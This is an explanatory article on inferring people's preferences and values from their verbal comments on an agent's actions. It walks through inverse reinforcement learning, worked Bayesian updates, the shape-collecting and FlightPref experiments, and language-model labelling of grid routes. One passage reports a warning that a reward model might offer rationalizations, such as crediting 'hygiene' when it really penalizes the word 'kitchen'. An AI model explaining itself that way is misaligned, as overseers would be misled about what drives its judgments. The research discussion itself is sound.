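# Inferring a person's values from what they say about an agent's actions, with a language model doing the inference

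## What is inferred, and from what evidence

An agent, such as a robot or a program that books flights, does something, and a person comments on it in ordinary words. A language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, infers what the person cares about from the action and the comment together. The aim is for the agent to act well in situations the person has not yet commented on.

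A household robot is charging in the kitchen when its owner walks in and says, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses this remark as an example and says the robot should infer that situations with both of them in the kitchen are bad. That reading is sensible, but others also fit. The owner may want a clear floor while cooking, or may think a robot that was just on the bathroom floor shouldn't be near food. They may also dislike the robot's camera, or need the socket for the kettle. Leaving the kitchen now is right under every reading, but the readings imply different actions in later situations.

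| What the owner may care about | Charge in the kitchen at night? | Enter the kitchen during cooking, on battery? | Charge in the living room while the owner reads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear floor while cooking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeping dirt away from food | No | No | Yes |
| Not having a camera around | Yes | No | No |
| A free kitchen socket | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A *response* is something a person says in ordinary language about an action the agent has taken or proposes. It may praise or blame, say what the agent should have done, or describe what is good or bad in general.

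### Trajectories, features and rewards

A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of an agent, such as a robot leaving the hall, entering the kitchen, docking and staying an hour. A *feature* is a property of an action or situation that a person may care about, such as the price of a flight or whether the owner is in the room. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each action or situation a number for how good the person considers it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward.

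The simplest reward function is a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a the action, φ(s, a) the list of feature values and w a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the robot's designers use two features, with weights of −3 and +1. The first feature equals 1 when the robot is in the kitchen with the owner and 0 otherwise; the second equals 1 when the robot ends up with a full battery. Charging in the kitchen with the owner there then scores −3 + 1 = −2, and charging there at midnight, when the owner isn't there, scores +1. The score of a whole trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps.

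Researchers still use this form. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the robot must recover such weights from demonstrations and verbal corrections. The list of features matters as much as the weights. If the designers had recorded only "in the kitchen" and not whether the owner was present, no choice of weights could distinguish breakfast from midnight. A verbal correction can name the missing feature, and the 2026 method uses language for this purpose.

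A *preference* is a person's ranking of options in a particular kind of case, such as preferring that the agent charge in the hallway rather than the kitchen at breakfast. A *value* is a more general standard that explains many of a person's preferences and applies to new cases. For example, privacy at home could explain the remark about the kitchen, a closed bedroom door and the tape over a laptop's camera.

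Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering shows that a person ranks A above B but not why, so a person who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues at greater length against treating preferences as basic when making AI systems act as people want, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the criticism to training chatbots on people's ratings. If these critics are right, remarks have an advantage over bare choices, because people often include their reasons in what they say.

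Most experiments in this area infer rather narrow preferences, not values. In the study by Sumers and colleagues, volunteers taught a partner which coloured shapes to collect, and the experimenters had decided in advance how much each shape was worth. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) come closer to values in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo what each counted as "respectful" behaviour by an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards, and asked nine more how a driverless car should act in moral dilemmas.

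### Inverse reinforcement learning

An older line of work, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and tried their algorithms on simple simulated tasks. They thought the problem worth solving because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's explainer *Learning from humans* illustrates the idea with driving. It is hard to write down how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, but one can record people driving and look for the weights that would make them drive that way.

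They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. People are not that reliable, so a common assumption in later work is softer: people choose better options more often, and the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

where c is the option the person picks, and the sum runs over every option c′ open to them, including c. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential: it is the least committal assumption (in technical terms, the maximum-entropy distribution) about a person who settles, on average, for something within a set margin of the best.

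Such an assumption about how a person's values produce what they do and say is called a *human model*. Given a human model, the inference is arithmetic. Suppose the owner is cooking and has to plug the robot in somewhere. The kitchen socket can fully charge the battery, but the hallway socket is too weak to. The owner picks the hallway. We can compare two hypotheses, with β set to 1.

- The owner minds the robot's company in the kitchen (weights −3 and +1). The kitchen scores −2 and the hallway 0, so the probability of picking the hallway is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88.
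- The owner does not mind (weights 0 and +1). The kitchen scores +1 and the hallway 0, so the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27.

These two probabilities are the *likelihoods*, or how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If both hypotheses seemed equally likely before the choice, each has a *prior* of one half. The *posterior*, the belief after the evidence, is then 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) for the first hypothesis, or about 77%. If the owner makes the same choice the next evening, and the two choices are independent given the weights, the posterior rises to 91%.

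The result depends strongly on β. A single choice raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 95% at β = 3, but provides no information at β = 0. If the owner was merely distracted, the β = 3 calculation would be badly misleading. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports more generally that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward, and that estimating β from the person's own behaviour helps to avoid this.

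A working IRL system searches over all possible weights rather than just two candidates, and it treats a demonstration as a choice among every trajectory the person could have taken, so the sum in the denominator becomes enormous. Exact calculation is often infeasible, as Jeon and colleagues note, so researchers approximate it or keep only the best-fitting reward. Even a perfect search may fail to rule out rival rewards, since a person who takes a longer route may value the scenery or, as in an example from *Data for IRL*, not know the shortcut.

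### What a language model adds

The choice rule needs a reward for each option, but a sentence does not have one. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat speaking as a choice among the sentences the person might have used, and link each sentence to the trajectories that fit it. "Avoid the rug" is linked to every path that stays off the rug, and its reward is the average reward of those paths. The choice rule can then be applied as before.

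But someone has to supply the links, which is manageable for a rug on a small grid. For the kitchen remark, a programmer would have to write down how likely a camera-shy owner is to say "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" rather than "stop looking at me", then do the same for the tidy owner and the owner with the kettle, and for whatever any of them might say next.

According to *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026), some earlier systems restricted people to a fixed set of instructions or a sentence pattern such as "Go to X", and others needed a large labelled dataset to train a neural network. The researchers instead used a language model to interpret people's comments. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid, trying to follow a path known only to the human evaluators. The model received the evaluator's comment, the agent's route, and the names and positions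 of landmarks, and it returned a list of squares, each marked 1 or 0. It turned "Go above the clock" into a positive mark on the correct square. The researchers wrote a prompt with worked examples, but they did not have to anticipate what people would say.

The language model can do this because it has learned, from a great deal of text, how people's remarks relate to what they want. It has no such knowledge of this particular owner, so the evidence about the individual still has to come from the responses. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues say explicitly that they want to learn subjective intentions the model does not already contain. The method still uses a model of the human, but it is now inside the language model, where no one can read it as they can read β in a formula.

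Researchers proposed using language as feedback before there were models that made it practical. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function, called a *reward model*, from a user's feedback and then training an agent to score well on it. The reward model separates what the agent should achieve from how the agent achieves it. They suggested natural language as one form of feedback, arguing that people find it easy to give and that a reward model that represents things in language might generalise in ways people can predict and be easier to interpret. Language can also be easier to give than a demonstration. Telling a robot to make coffee at eight every morning takes one sentence, whereas showing it means making coffee at eight for several days.

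They warned that a reward model's internal workings will not match short phrases neatly by default, so someone would probably have to train the model to put them into words "without producing rationalizations". A rationalisation here is an account that sounds plausible but does not describe what determines the scores. For example, a model might explain its low score for charging in the kitchen with "the owner values hygiene" when it actually marks down any trajectory that contains the word "kitchen". It could then fail to mark down a trajectory in which the robot tracks mud into the pantry.

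### The steps of the task

Methods differ in the details, but the full task runs in this order.

1. **Show an action.** The agent acts, or proposes to, and the person sees enough of the surroundings to judge. Blair and colleagues sort the available trajectories into groups of similar ones and show one from each, so that the person does not spend their patience on near-duplicates.
2. **Collect a response.** The person comments in their own words, ideally with a reason ("This is not respectful because...").
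3. **Infer.** The language model takes the action, its setting and the response, together with any earlier pairs. It produces marks on actions, written rules, or several rival explanations with a probability for each.
4. **Check.** In the Waterloo study the model lists the features it has inferred the person is using, along with some they may not have considered, and the person explains which of them matter. A researcher can also compare the system's predictions with the person's verdicts on *held-out cases*, which the person has judged but the system has not seen.
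5. **Act, or ask again.** If the answer is clear enough for the decision at hand, the agent acts on it. If not, the system picks another case. Blair and colleagues choose the trajectory on which the model comes closest to an even split between "respectful" and "disrespectful".

For the kitchen robot, a good next case to ask about is charging in the kitchen at midnight. If the person objects, that would suggest their concern is dirt, since the other three explanations would allow it.

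### Instructions, corrections and accounts of values

Following an instruction is a different task from inferring preferences, though both can start from the same sentence. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." An agent that only follows instructions books the flight. An agent that infers preferences also uses the choice to infer what the customer wants in carrier, price and other features, so that it can help choose the next flight if the customer doesn't want to go through the list again.

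Much other language feedback also applies only to the current task. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts such feedback by when it takes effect. A message like "Step 3 has an error" redirects one attempt but doesn't change the model for future tasks. Feedback used in training does last, since it changes the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, not the feature weights w), but often only in compressed form. A judgment that answer A beats answer B because it covers an awkward case can be reduced to "A over B", without the reason.

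Training directly on corrected outputs has a similar limit. In an experiment in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), one language model drafts text and a second plays a user who edits the draft to suit a hidden list of preferences, such as "structured" and "respectful". The researchers then train the first model on the edits. If it works, this training improves the model's drafts, but it doesn't produce a statement of the preferences on the list.

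The inference produces an account of the person's values, or at least their preferences, that an agent can apply to new cases. This account may be a set of weights or a reward model, which few owners could read, or it may be plain sentences. CLIPR, the method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), learns a set of rules about the user, and a language model uses them to choose among possible actions for a new request. An owner could read a rule such as "do not charge in the kitchen while I am cooking", delete it if it is wrong, or transfer it to their next robot. After each decision, the user accepts the choice or names a better one. CLIPR uses that feedback to correct mistakes in what it first learned, and it assumes that the user's preferences don't change while the system is in use.

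## Calculating reward weights from a person's words

Before language models could interpret a stranger's remarks, researchers wrote out the whole inference by hand. This section works through two of these methods, one for a game of collecting coloured shapes and the other for booking flights. Newer methods have overtaken both, but readers can see every assumption these two make about how people talk, written as a number or a rule, which they can't do with the assumptions inside a language model.

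### Evaluative, imperative and descriptive responses

Sumers and colleagues studied comments in a two-player game between a learner and a teacher. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field of 20 coloured shapes and collect some of them. The teacher could see what each shape was worth, from −10 to 10 points, and commented by chat afterwards. A shape's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its outline determined how many. In one version, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. The researchers shuffled the colours and outlines to make 36 reward functions and gave each teacher one.

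They sorted the teachers' comments into three kinds, drawing on research into how human teachers give feedback.

- An *evaluative response* praises or blames what the agent did. "Great job" is one.
- An *imperative response* states what the agent should have done, as in "You should have gone to the living room."
- A *descriptive response* states which features are good or bad. The kitchen remark, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", belongs here.

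The kind of remark determines which features the praise or blame applies to. "Great job" names no features, so the learner has to take them from the trajectory it has just completed. "You should have gone to the living room" is about a trajectory that never happened, so the learner takes the features from that one. With a descriptive remark, it takes them from the words themselves. If a program classified the kitchen remark as evaluative, it would apply the blame to every feature of the robot's trajectory, including the full battery.

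| Comment from the game | Kind | Where the features come from | Tone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | The shapes just collected | +17 |
| "Not a good move" | Evaluative | The shapes just collected | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | The shapes in the top left corner | +17 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow | −16 |

The 104 pairs played ten rounds each and produced 1,040 messages. Evaluative responses appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in only 6% (a round could contain more than one kind). These shares are approximate because a program sorted the responses with good but imperfect accuracy. A system that accepted only commands would have had nothing to learn from in most rounds. Commands were probably rare because they were hard to give. The learner could collect any of 124 combinations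 of shapes, and saying that pink squares are good is easier than spelling out the best combination.

Teachers also changed what they said during the game. They began with descriptions, moved to plain praise as learners improved, and went back to descriptions when learners did badly on the sixth field. The mix of responses therefore depends on both who is talking and how well the agent is doing.

### From tone to weights

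To turn a comment into numbers, the program first split it at punctuation marks. A classifier trained on 685 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand then sorted the pieces by kind. The program identified features by matching words against lists, so "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet" all counted as the same colour. VADER, an off-the-shelf tool made for social media posts, scored the tone between −1 and 1, and the program multiplied that score by 30.

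The learner then treats the tone as a noisy measurement of the teacher's weights:

ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²)

Here ζ (zeta) is the tone score, f lists how much the comment refers to each feature, and w is the list of weights the learner is trying to infer. N stands for the normal distribution, or bell curve. The formula assumes that the tone of a person's comment is, on average, the weighted sum of the features it refers to, with σ² setting how far the tone typically varies from that average. Like the exponential choice rule, this is a human model, but it connects reward to tone instead of to choices.

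An example with two features, pink and yellow, shows the calculation. Before any comment, the learner's best guess for each weight is 0, with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5). The learner is therefore about 95% sure that each weight lies between −10 and 10, the range of values players had seen in practice. The noise variance σ² is 0.5. Sumers and colleagues used these settings.

**Praise for a mixed haul.** The learner collects three pink shapes and one yellow one, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. The program scales the features to add up to 1, so f is 0.75 for pink and 0.25 for yellow. The learner expected a tone of 0, since both weights were 0, and it has to share out the surprise of 17 between them. Each weight moves by its variance times its share of the haul, divided by the total variance of the tone:

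- total variance = 25 × 0.75² + 25 × 0.25² + 0.5 = 16.125
- pink = (25 × 0.75 / 16.125) × 17 ≈ 19.8
- yellow = (25 × 0.25 / 16.125) × 17 ≈ 6.6

Yellow gets some credit just because it was part of the haul. The praise determines the haul's total value fairly well but gives little information about how to divide it between pink and yellow. Pink at 22 and yellow at 0 would explain the praise about as well as pink at 27 and yellow at −15. The learner records this as a negative covariance, about −7.3, which means that if yellow is worth less, pink must be worth more. The variance of pink has fallen to 3.2, while that of yellow is still 22.6.

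**"Yellow is bad"** scores −16 and refers only to yellow, so f is 0 for pink and 1 for yellow. The learner predicted +6.6, so the surprise is −22.6. The total variance is now 22.6 + 0.5 = 23.1.

- yellow = 6.6 + (22.6 / 23.1) × (−22.6) ≈ −15.5
- pink = 19.8 + (−7.3 / 23.1) × (−22.6) ≈ 26.9

| | Pink | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before any comment | 0 | 0 |
| After the praise | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| After "Yellow is bad" | 26.9 | −15.5 |

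The comment about yellow raises the weight on pink because the earlier praise still has to be explained. If yellow is bad, the yellow shape made the haul worse, so the pink ones must have been good enough to earn the praise anyway. People reason this way too when, for example, someone praises a curry topped with coriander and later says they can't stand coriander. We infer that they liked the rest of the curry a lot.

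But this inference is reliable only if the teacher was praising everything the agent collected. The teacher may not have noticed the yellow shape, or may have been polite, or pleased that this round went better than the last. In each of these cases, the formula still gives pink seven extra points that the praise doesn't justify.

The noise variance is also questionable. A variance of 0.5 means a typical error of about 0.7 on a scale from −30 to 30, which assumes that people choose very precisely between "good job" and "excellent". After two comments, the learner in the example is sure of pink's weight to within about one point. With a noise variance of 25, the same two comments would give 8.9 for pink and −6.5 for yellow. The ordering is the same, but the learner would be much readier to revise its estimates. The noise variance plays the same role as β in the choice rule, and Sumers and colleagues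 chose it by trying several values and keeping one that worked well, not by measuring how closely people's tone follows their preferences.

Using a single tone score is another weakness, because a comment like "The start is good, but the end is bad" contains two judgments, and averaging them loses both. In a later comparison by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, using labels from a language model produced less than half the error of spreading one tone score over the whole trajectory.

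### What people leave unsaid

Teachers in the game often wrote just "top left" or "pink circles". These phrases have no tone for VADER to score, but any human partner would take them as recommendations. Understanding them takes *pragmatic inference*, which means inferring meaning from a speaker's choice to say one thing rather than another. *PragReST* (2026), which trains language models to do this better, describes it as comparing what the speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something different.

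Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain pragmatic inference with a standard example from linguistics. Alice says she ate some of the cookies. This is literally true even if she ate them all, but in that case "all" would have been more informative. Since she didn't say "all", Bob concludes that there are cookies left. The usual formal version has three layers: a literal listener who knows only what the words mean, a speaker who chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener who infers from the words why the speaker chose them. Bob's conclusion depends on his assumptions about how Alice chooses her words, so it may be wrong if she says "some" out of habit.

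For the shape game, the researchers added two rules of thumb to the regression instead of building all three layers. They called the result the "pragmatic" learner, as opposed to the "literal" one.

The first rule treats a neutral comment as mild praise, with a tone of +15, so "pink circles" is read as "pink circles are good". The second rule assumes that teachers mention what matters, so after every update the learner makes another update that lowers the weights of all the features the teacher did not mention.

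The second rule pulls the weights of unmentioned features towards −30, although they should move towards zero if those features don't matter. A feature that a teacher never mentions therefore slowly comes to look like one they dislike. In the worked example, the rule would lower the weight for pink after "Yellow is bad", only because the teacher didn't mention pink. The rule can help in a game where most of the talk is about which shapes to collect, but it would be a poor assumption for a household robot, whose owner may care about the cat without ever mentioning it.

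### How well the learners played

To test the method live, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 more people as teachers and paired each with one of three artificial learners. Two were the literal and pragmatic versions of the regression. The third was a small neural network that they had trained to predict the teacher's weights directly from a comment and a trajectory, without any rules about tone or kinds of response. The score is the percentage of the best possible points, averaged over ten rounds.

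| Learner | Live score | Score when learning only from descriptive responses by many teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal regression | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic regression | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | not tested |

The two rules of thumb added about eight points, which brought the pragmatic learner close to the human one. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair in both directions, though. Human learners saw their score after every round, which gave them information about the shapes' values that the programs never got. But some human learners ignored their teachers, and the researchers kept those pairs in the data. It is safest to read the result as evidence that the regression extracts a good deal from people's comments. The result doesn't show whether a program understood the comments as well as a person would.

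The right-hand column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers drew old comments at random from many teachers and checked the learner on 100 new fields. The neural network did far better there than with a single live teacher. Sumers and colleagues suspect that individual habits of speech hurt its performance, and that mixing teachers averaged the habits out. If so, that is a problem for learning what one particular person cares about, because there are no other teachers to average over. The network also misread descriptive comments with a negative tone, which had been rare in its training data. It had trouble with "Yellow is bad," for example, which the regression handled easily.

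Over the rounds, learners with a live teacher improved faster than learners that received replayed comments written for someone else, presumably because a live teacher responds to the learner's current mistakes.

### Why say "the JetBlue flight"?

The regression takes a comment's tone and topic at face value and adds two rules of thumb. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* also models the speaker's choice of words. In its example of the customer who asks for the JetBlue flight, that flight is also expensive. From the choice of flight alone, an agent might conclude that the customer likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the customer could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't, which suggests that they care about the airline. Their price preference is still unknown, and they may well prefer cheap flights but have accepted this fare to fly JetBlue.

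The model assumes that speakers want two things from their words. They want the right flight now, and they want the agent to know what they like, so that it can choose well next time:

p(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The left side is the probability that a customer says u, given their preference weights θ and the set M of flights on offer. The term p_action is the probability of choosing those words to get the right flight from this set. The term p_reward is the probability of choosing them to describe one's preferences, regardless of which flights are on offer. The number α, which the researchers call the speaker's nearsightedness, sets the balance between the two. At α = 1, the customer thinks only about the current booking.

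A made-up example shows what α does. Suppose the customer likes either JetBlue or expensive flights, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start. The only JetBlue flight on the list is also the most expensive. The customer can say "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight".

Under either hypothesis the customer wants the same flight, and either phrase will get it, so p_action is 0.5 for each phrase. Now suppose that people who are describing their preferences name the right one 90% of the time. Then p_reward for "the JetBlue flight" is 0.9 if the customer likes JetBlue and 0.1 if they like expensive flights. With α at 0.5, the likelihoods are

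- likes JetBlue: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- likes expensive flights: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

and the agent ends up 70% confident that the customer likes JetBlue. At α = 1 it would stay at 50% and learn nothing, because the words only point to a flight that both hypotheses favour. At α = 0 it would jump to 90%.

On the next trip, the JetBlue flight is the cheap one, and the customer asks for JetBlue again. A customer who prefers expensive flights would now want a different flight, so p_action for "the JetBlue flight" falls to 0 under that hypothesis and rises to 1 under the other. The agent's confidence rises to about 98% because the new options let it distinguish between two explanations that it couldn't tell apart from the first booking.

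In the real system, p_action has two parts. The first is the exponential choice rule, which gives the flight the customer wants. Its β is set to infinity, so customers always want their best option. The second part estimates which words would lead a listener to that flight. The researchers used BERT, an early language model, for the second part and for p_reward, and trained it further on remarks from their experiment. The things a speaker could have said instead came from a fixed list of short remarks by other participants.

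### What the flight experiment found

The remarks come from a game called FlightPref, in which one person played a customer and another a booking assistant. Each customer had eight weights for features such as carrier, price and number of stops, and each weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In every round the pair saw three flights. The assistant could book one, earning 25 points if it was the customer's favourite and losing 100 if it wasn't, or could give up 20 points to ask for another remark. This scoring gave customers a reason to say things that would still be useful later. The 813 games produced 2,568 remarks.

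Customers used that freedom in very different ways. One wrote "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies a flight and reveals almost nothing else. Others tried to list all their preferences at once. Many wrote something in between, such as "one stop that is short".

To score a method, the researchers generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and checked how often the inferred weights picked the customer's true favourite. Guessing would get a third right.

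| Method | Correct choices on new flights |
|---|---|
| Words only as pointers to a flight (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Words only as descriptions of preferences (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| For comparison: three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 12% is relative. The full model scored 59.1%, compared with 52.8% for the model that treats words only as pointers, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. That is a real improvement over the earlier practice of turning a sentence into an action and then running IRL on the action. But the full model scored only 1.3 points higher than the version that uses only descriptions, so most of the benefit came from treating remarks as evidence about preferences.

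Modelling what else the speaker could have said mattered more than the mixing. Two variants inferred the weights directly from the remark, without calculating how likely the speaker was to choose those words over others. They scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

The descriptions helped most early in a game, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first. Later descriptions repeated earlier ones, while each new choice of flight still revealed something about the features nobody had mentioned. This is a good reason to use the action as evidence even when the person is talkative.

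These figures probably overstate how well the method works somewhat, since the researchers tested it on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. About a quarter of the time, their program misidentified the flight a customer was asking for, and each mistake affected the weights. Accuracy rose when the researchers skipped those rounds.

### How far ahead is the speaker thinking?

FlightPref uses α = 0.5 for every customer and every remark, although people clearly differ. The paper's analysis shows that ignoring this hurts performance, since an imaginary system that always knew whether to treat a remark as a pointer or as a description would have reached 62.9%. But it is often hard to know which a remark is. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may be fond of JetBlue, or may just be making clear which cheap flight they mean.

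*How to talk so AI will learn* addresses the problem by inferring the speaker's time horizon along with their preferences. In its mushroom experiment, participants advised tourists who would pick mushrooms at one, two or four patches, but they could see only the first patch. For each tourist, they chose either an instruction (pick this mushroom) or a description (spotted ones are worth +1) from a menu. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch, and switched to descriptions, which would still be useful without the adviser there, when the tourist would visit more. Of the 99 participants whose data the researchers kept, 96 used both kinds of advice.

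A listener can infer the speaker's horizon from the kind of statement they make. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the mushrooms in front of them, so the listener should be careful about generalizing from it, while a description is probably meant to apply more widely. The program that inferred the horizon in this way earned an average of 0.94 points per mushroom on future patches, where perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. A program that took the words literally earned 0.79, and two that assumed the same fixed horizon for everyone earned 0.83 and 0.91.

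Surprisingly, inferring the horizon did slightly better than being told it (0.93). It seems the participants did not behave exactly as the theory predicted for someone with that horizon. They also regularly told the truth when the theory predicted exaggeration. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's winnings should call spotted mushrooms +2 when they are worth +1, if that makes the tourist choose better. Because the speaker model was explicit, the researchers could see where it was wrong and suggest a repair.

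A language model also has to judge how reliable each speaker is, and it may do so badly even when it has the relevant information. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), every model tested reported that one of two speakers gave instructions that were easier to follow. Yet the models either guessed with high confidence when asking a question would have helped, or asked the reliable speaker needless questions.

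### Fixed features and invented preferences

Both hand-built methods work only with features that someone listed in advance. The shape game used colours and outlines, and the flight task used eight features. If a remark concerns something that isn't on the list, such as the kitchen robot's camera, the regression attributes the remark to the closest listed feature, and more remarks like it only make the learner more certain of the wrong weight.

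The methods for interpreting remarks were just as specific to their tasks. The word lists for the shape game contain terms like "magenta" and "top left", which would be useless for interpreting remarks about flights. The flight system needed thousands of remarks from people playing the flight game. Applying either method to a new task meant redoing most of the work.

A language model can take over this part without replacing the arithmetic. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps a bell-curve update much like the one in the worked example and uses it to learn from a driver who nudges the steering wheel while saying what is wrong. A language model identifies the features the remark is about and estimates how much each weight should change, with a confidence level. "Stay away from cones" produces a large change to one weight, whereas "Stay away!" alone, next to a cone and a puddle,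 produces cautious changes to both weights. On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the inferred weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 from steering corrections alone.

The language model thus sets the noise variance separately for each remark, whereas Sumers and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 for all of them. This is more flexible but harder to check. Abi Nader and colleagues say they assume that the language model's proposed changes are right on average and that its confidence indicates how accurate they are. The designers still choose the features, and the driving experiments used at most six.

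The other limitation is that no participant in the shape game or in FlightPref expressed a preference of their own. The instructions for the flight game asked customers to "pretend that these are the kinds of flights you actually like". This was a sensible way to begin, because it gave the researchers an exact answer key, which they could never have had for real preferences. But a person reading from a table of weights knows precisely what they want and never changes their mind. Because the weights were arbitrary, participants also had no reasons to give for them, and there was no underlying value to discover. Real customers may find out what they think of long layovers only when someone offers them one. They also have predictable tastes, such as preferring low fares, while the flight model began each game by treating every set of weights as equally likely.

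The flight task is a good test for language models, though, because it has an answer key and an exact calculation to compare them with. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a simpler version in which simulated customers reveal their choices but not their reasons. An exact calculation picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, stayed at 37% throughout. It reached 76% after being trained to imitate the exact calculation's guesses, including the wrong ones, but only 61% after being trained on the customers' true choices. The wrong guesses apparently helped because they were reasonable given the evidence available at the time, so the model could learn how to weigh partial evidence.

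Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside these trained models for the reward weights that are explicit in FlightPref. They could estimate the customer's preferences from patterns in the middle layers of the model that had imitated the calculation. When they altered those patterns to insert a different belief about the customer, the recommendations changed somewhat, but no single layer accounted for the whole effect.

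## Using a language model to label actions as good or bad

QuickLAP, the driving system, uses a language model to adjust the weights on a short list of features. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give the language model a narrower task, which is to read a comment and label particular situations as good (1) or bad (0). A separate reward model then learns from the labels. Each label applies to one situation, so researchers who know the correct labels can count how often the language model is wrong.

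### From a comment to a new route

In the main experiment, only the human evaluators can see the path, which is drawn in grey on their screens. The grid has 5 by 10 squares and represents a house, with four household objects as landmarks. In each attempt, the agent takes ten steps, each up or to the right, and the evaluator then types a comment. A run consists of four such rounds.

GPT-4o, the language model in the main experiment, receives two pieces of text. One changes every time and contains the comment, the route and the landmarks. An off-the-shelf object detector finds the landmarks. The squares have chess names such as b3 because older models often mixed up the two numbers in coordinates like (2, 3).

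The researchers wrote the rest of the prompt by hand for this grid, and it stays the same throughout. It tells the model to first classify the comment as a description of the goal, an instruction or an evaluation of the route. For instance, "To the left of the lamp is good" could be praise for a square the agent crossed or advice about where to go next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback* (Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the method, used the evaluative, imperative and descriptive categories from the shape game. The fixed text also contains worked examples. The model has to return its squares and labels in a preset format so that the next program can read them.

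The reward model for the grid is a table with one entry per square. Each entry is a *beta distribution*, a curve that describes a belief about a number between 0 and 1, here the probability that the square is good. Two counts, a and b, set the curve's shape, and its average is a / (a + b). A square is either on the path or off it, so both counts start at 0.5, which puts most of the belief near 0 and 1. A positive label adds 1 to a, and a negative label adds 1 to b.

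Suppose the agent starts at a1, its first three steps go up, and the clock is on b2. The evaluator writes, "Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Go above the clock." The first sentence is an evaluation, so the model looks up steps 1 and 2 in the trajectory and finds a2 and a3. The second is an instruction, so the model takes the clock's position from the list of landmarks and works out that the square above it is b3. It returns positive labels for a2, a3 and b3.

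| Square | Label | a | b | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 (step 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| a3 (step 2) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| b3 (above the clock, not visited) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| a4 (step 3) | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The agent then calculates which ten-step route has the highest total. A route that repeats the old third step to a4 scores 2 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.5, while one that turns right to b3 scores 3 × 0.75 + 7 × 0.5 = 5.75, so the agent turns right. Beyond b3 all the squares are tied, so the choice is arbitrary. If the agent goes up to b4 and the evaluator writes "Step 4 is wrong", b4 drops to 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, and the next route goes right to c3 instead.

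The update gives every label the same weight, whereas Abi Nader and colleagues have the language model attach a confidence to each change. A wrong label therefore shifts the estimate as much as a correct one. If the model had misplaced the clock and marked b3 as bad, one correct label later would only bring b3 back to 0.5.

### What the instructions changed

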